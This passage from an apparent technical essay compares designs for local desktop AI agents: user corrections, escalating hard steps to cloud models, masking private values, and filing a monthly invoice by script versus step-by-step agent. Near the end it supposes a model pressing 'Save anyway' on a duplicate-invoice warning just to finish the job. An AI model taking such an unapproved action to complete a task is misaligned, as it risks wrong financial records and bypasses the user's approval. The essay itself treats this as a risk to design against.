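That is a large improvement for about a minute of typing and drawing, but it probably overstates what an ordinary user could achieve. The person making the corrections had helped design the system and knew what to look for, and the minute doesn't include the time spent watching. There was also no comparison with running the 26 tasks again without help. All 38 tasks were known failures, yet the agent completed 12 of them when it tried them alone, so another attempt might have completed some of the rest.

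In two of the three tasks that still failed, the agent started with a bad plan and then strayed further from the task. A user might catch a bad plan by reading it before the agent begins, but bad plans can look sensible. In a separate test, the agent could carry out 97% of the steps in its plans, but the plans covered only 62% of the stages the task required.

A harness that reads the tree of screen elements could let the user correct the agent by clicking the right element, then pass that element's reference to the model. Unlike a drawing on a screenshot, this correction doesn't require a model that can process images. Nobody has tested this with a small local model, which would still have to turn the correction into a better plan.

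### Sending hard steps to a cloud model

A local agent can do the easy steps itself and hand the rest to a stronger model. *OpenPhone* (2025) found that small models on phones failed many tasks only at the last step, so a cloud model might be needed only briefly. Its system estimates a task's difficulty to decide when and how often to check progress. *MAI-UI Technical Report* (2025) has the local model compare its actions with the instructions every few steps. If the actions deviate from the instructions, the cloud model takes over with the same record of the task, unless the screen contains private data. *Bringing local models and sandboxed tools to Windows and GitHub Copilot* (Nikoletich and Schaefer, 2026) announced a similar automatic choice between local and cloud models for programming.

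The weak point is deciding when to get help. If the local model decides, it has to detect its own mistakes, which the small models tested by Bu and colleagues often failed to do. A cloud model could monitor the work continuously instead, but it would then have access to everything. The benefit may also be small. In tests by Bang and colleagues, monitoring by a cloud model raised Qwen3.5-9B's completion rate by at most about five percentage points.

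Under the rule in *MAI-UI*, a banking task stays with the weaker model. That protects the user's data, but it means that the tasks people most want to keep private get the least help. *PAAC* (2026) instead replaces private values with placeholders before anything leaves the device. Applied to a snapshot, this might look like:

```
- textbox "Supplier" [ref=e11]: "[COMPANY_1]"
- textbox "Amount due" [ref=e12]: "[AMOUNT_1]"
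```

The cloud model can still identify the next field, and software on the user's computer keeps the real values. But this still reveals to the cloud service what kind of information is on the screen, and anything the detector misses reaches the service unchanged. The cloud model also can't check whether the amount is right.

Osaurus covers all text in a screenshot before sending it to a cloud model, and sends it only if the user agrees. This is safer, but the cloud model receives only a picture of boxes and icons. None of these arrangements work without an internet connection, so the harness needs a rule for whether to continue with the local model or stop.

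### Filing an invoice in two ways

Suppose a supplier emails a PDF invoice every month, and the user wants the agent to save it in a folder and enter the supplier, invoice number, amount and due date in an accounting program. One design uses a script from an earlier successful run, calls a local model if a step fails, and always stops before the final Save. In the other design, a local model chooses every step, and the harness checks each action and uses Osaurus's default confirmations.

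| Part of the task | Script with a model in reserve | Model at every step |
|---|---|---|
| Save the PDF | Runs by itself | Finds the message, then asks before saving |
| Read the invoice | Copies the text next to fixed labels | The model reads the text |
| Choose the supplier | Runs by itself | Asks |
| Fill in the number, amount and date | Runs by itself | Asks three times |
| Press Save | Shows all four values and asks | Asks |
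| Check the result | Looks up the invoice number in the program | Sees that the form has closed |

In an ordinary month, the script prompts the user once and finishes in well under a minute, while the other agent prompts them six times. If that agent needs about 12 steps at 15 to 30 seconds each, it takes three to six minutes, plus the time the user spends answering, and could hit the five-minute limit.

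Then an update to the accounting program changes the supplier field's name and identifier. The script can't find the field, so it calls the model for that one step and continues. The step-by-step agent reads the new name in the snapshot and probably carries on as before.

The next month, the supplier redesigns the invoice, and the label "Total" is now next to the amount before tax. The script copies the wrong figure without any step failing, so it doesn't call the model, and the error is caught only if the user compares the figure with the PDF before approving it. The step-by-step agent might take the words "before tax" into account, but a small model could easily make the same mistake. The agent's question about the amount is the fourth of six, and by then the user may no longer be reading closely.

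A month later, pressing Save opens a dialog with the message "An invoice with this number already exists" and the buttons "Save anyway" and "Cancel". The script has no step for this, so it calls the model, which might press "Save anyway" to finish the job unless the harness requires approval for that too. The step-by-step agent has to ask before pressing it. Both should stop here and show the user the earlier entry, because the supplier may have sent the same invoice twice or used the same number for a new one.
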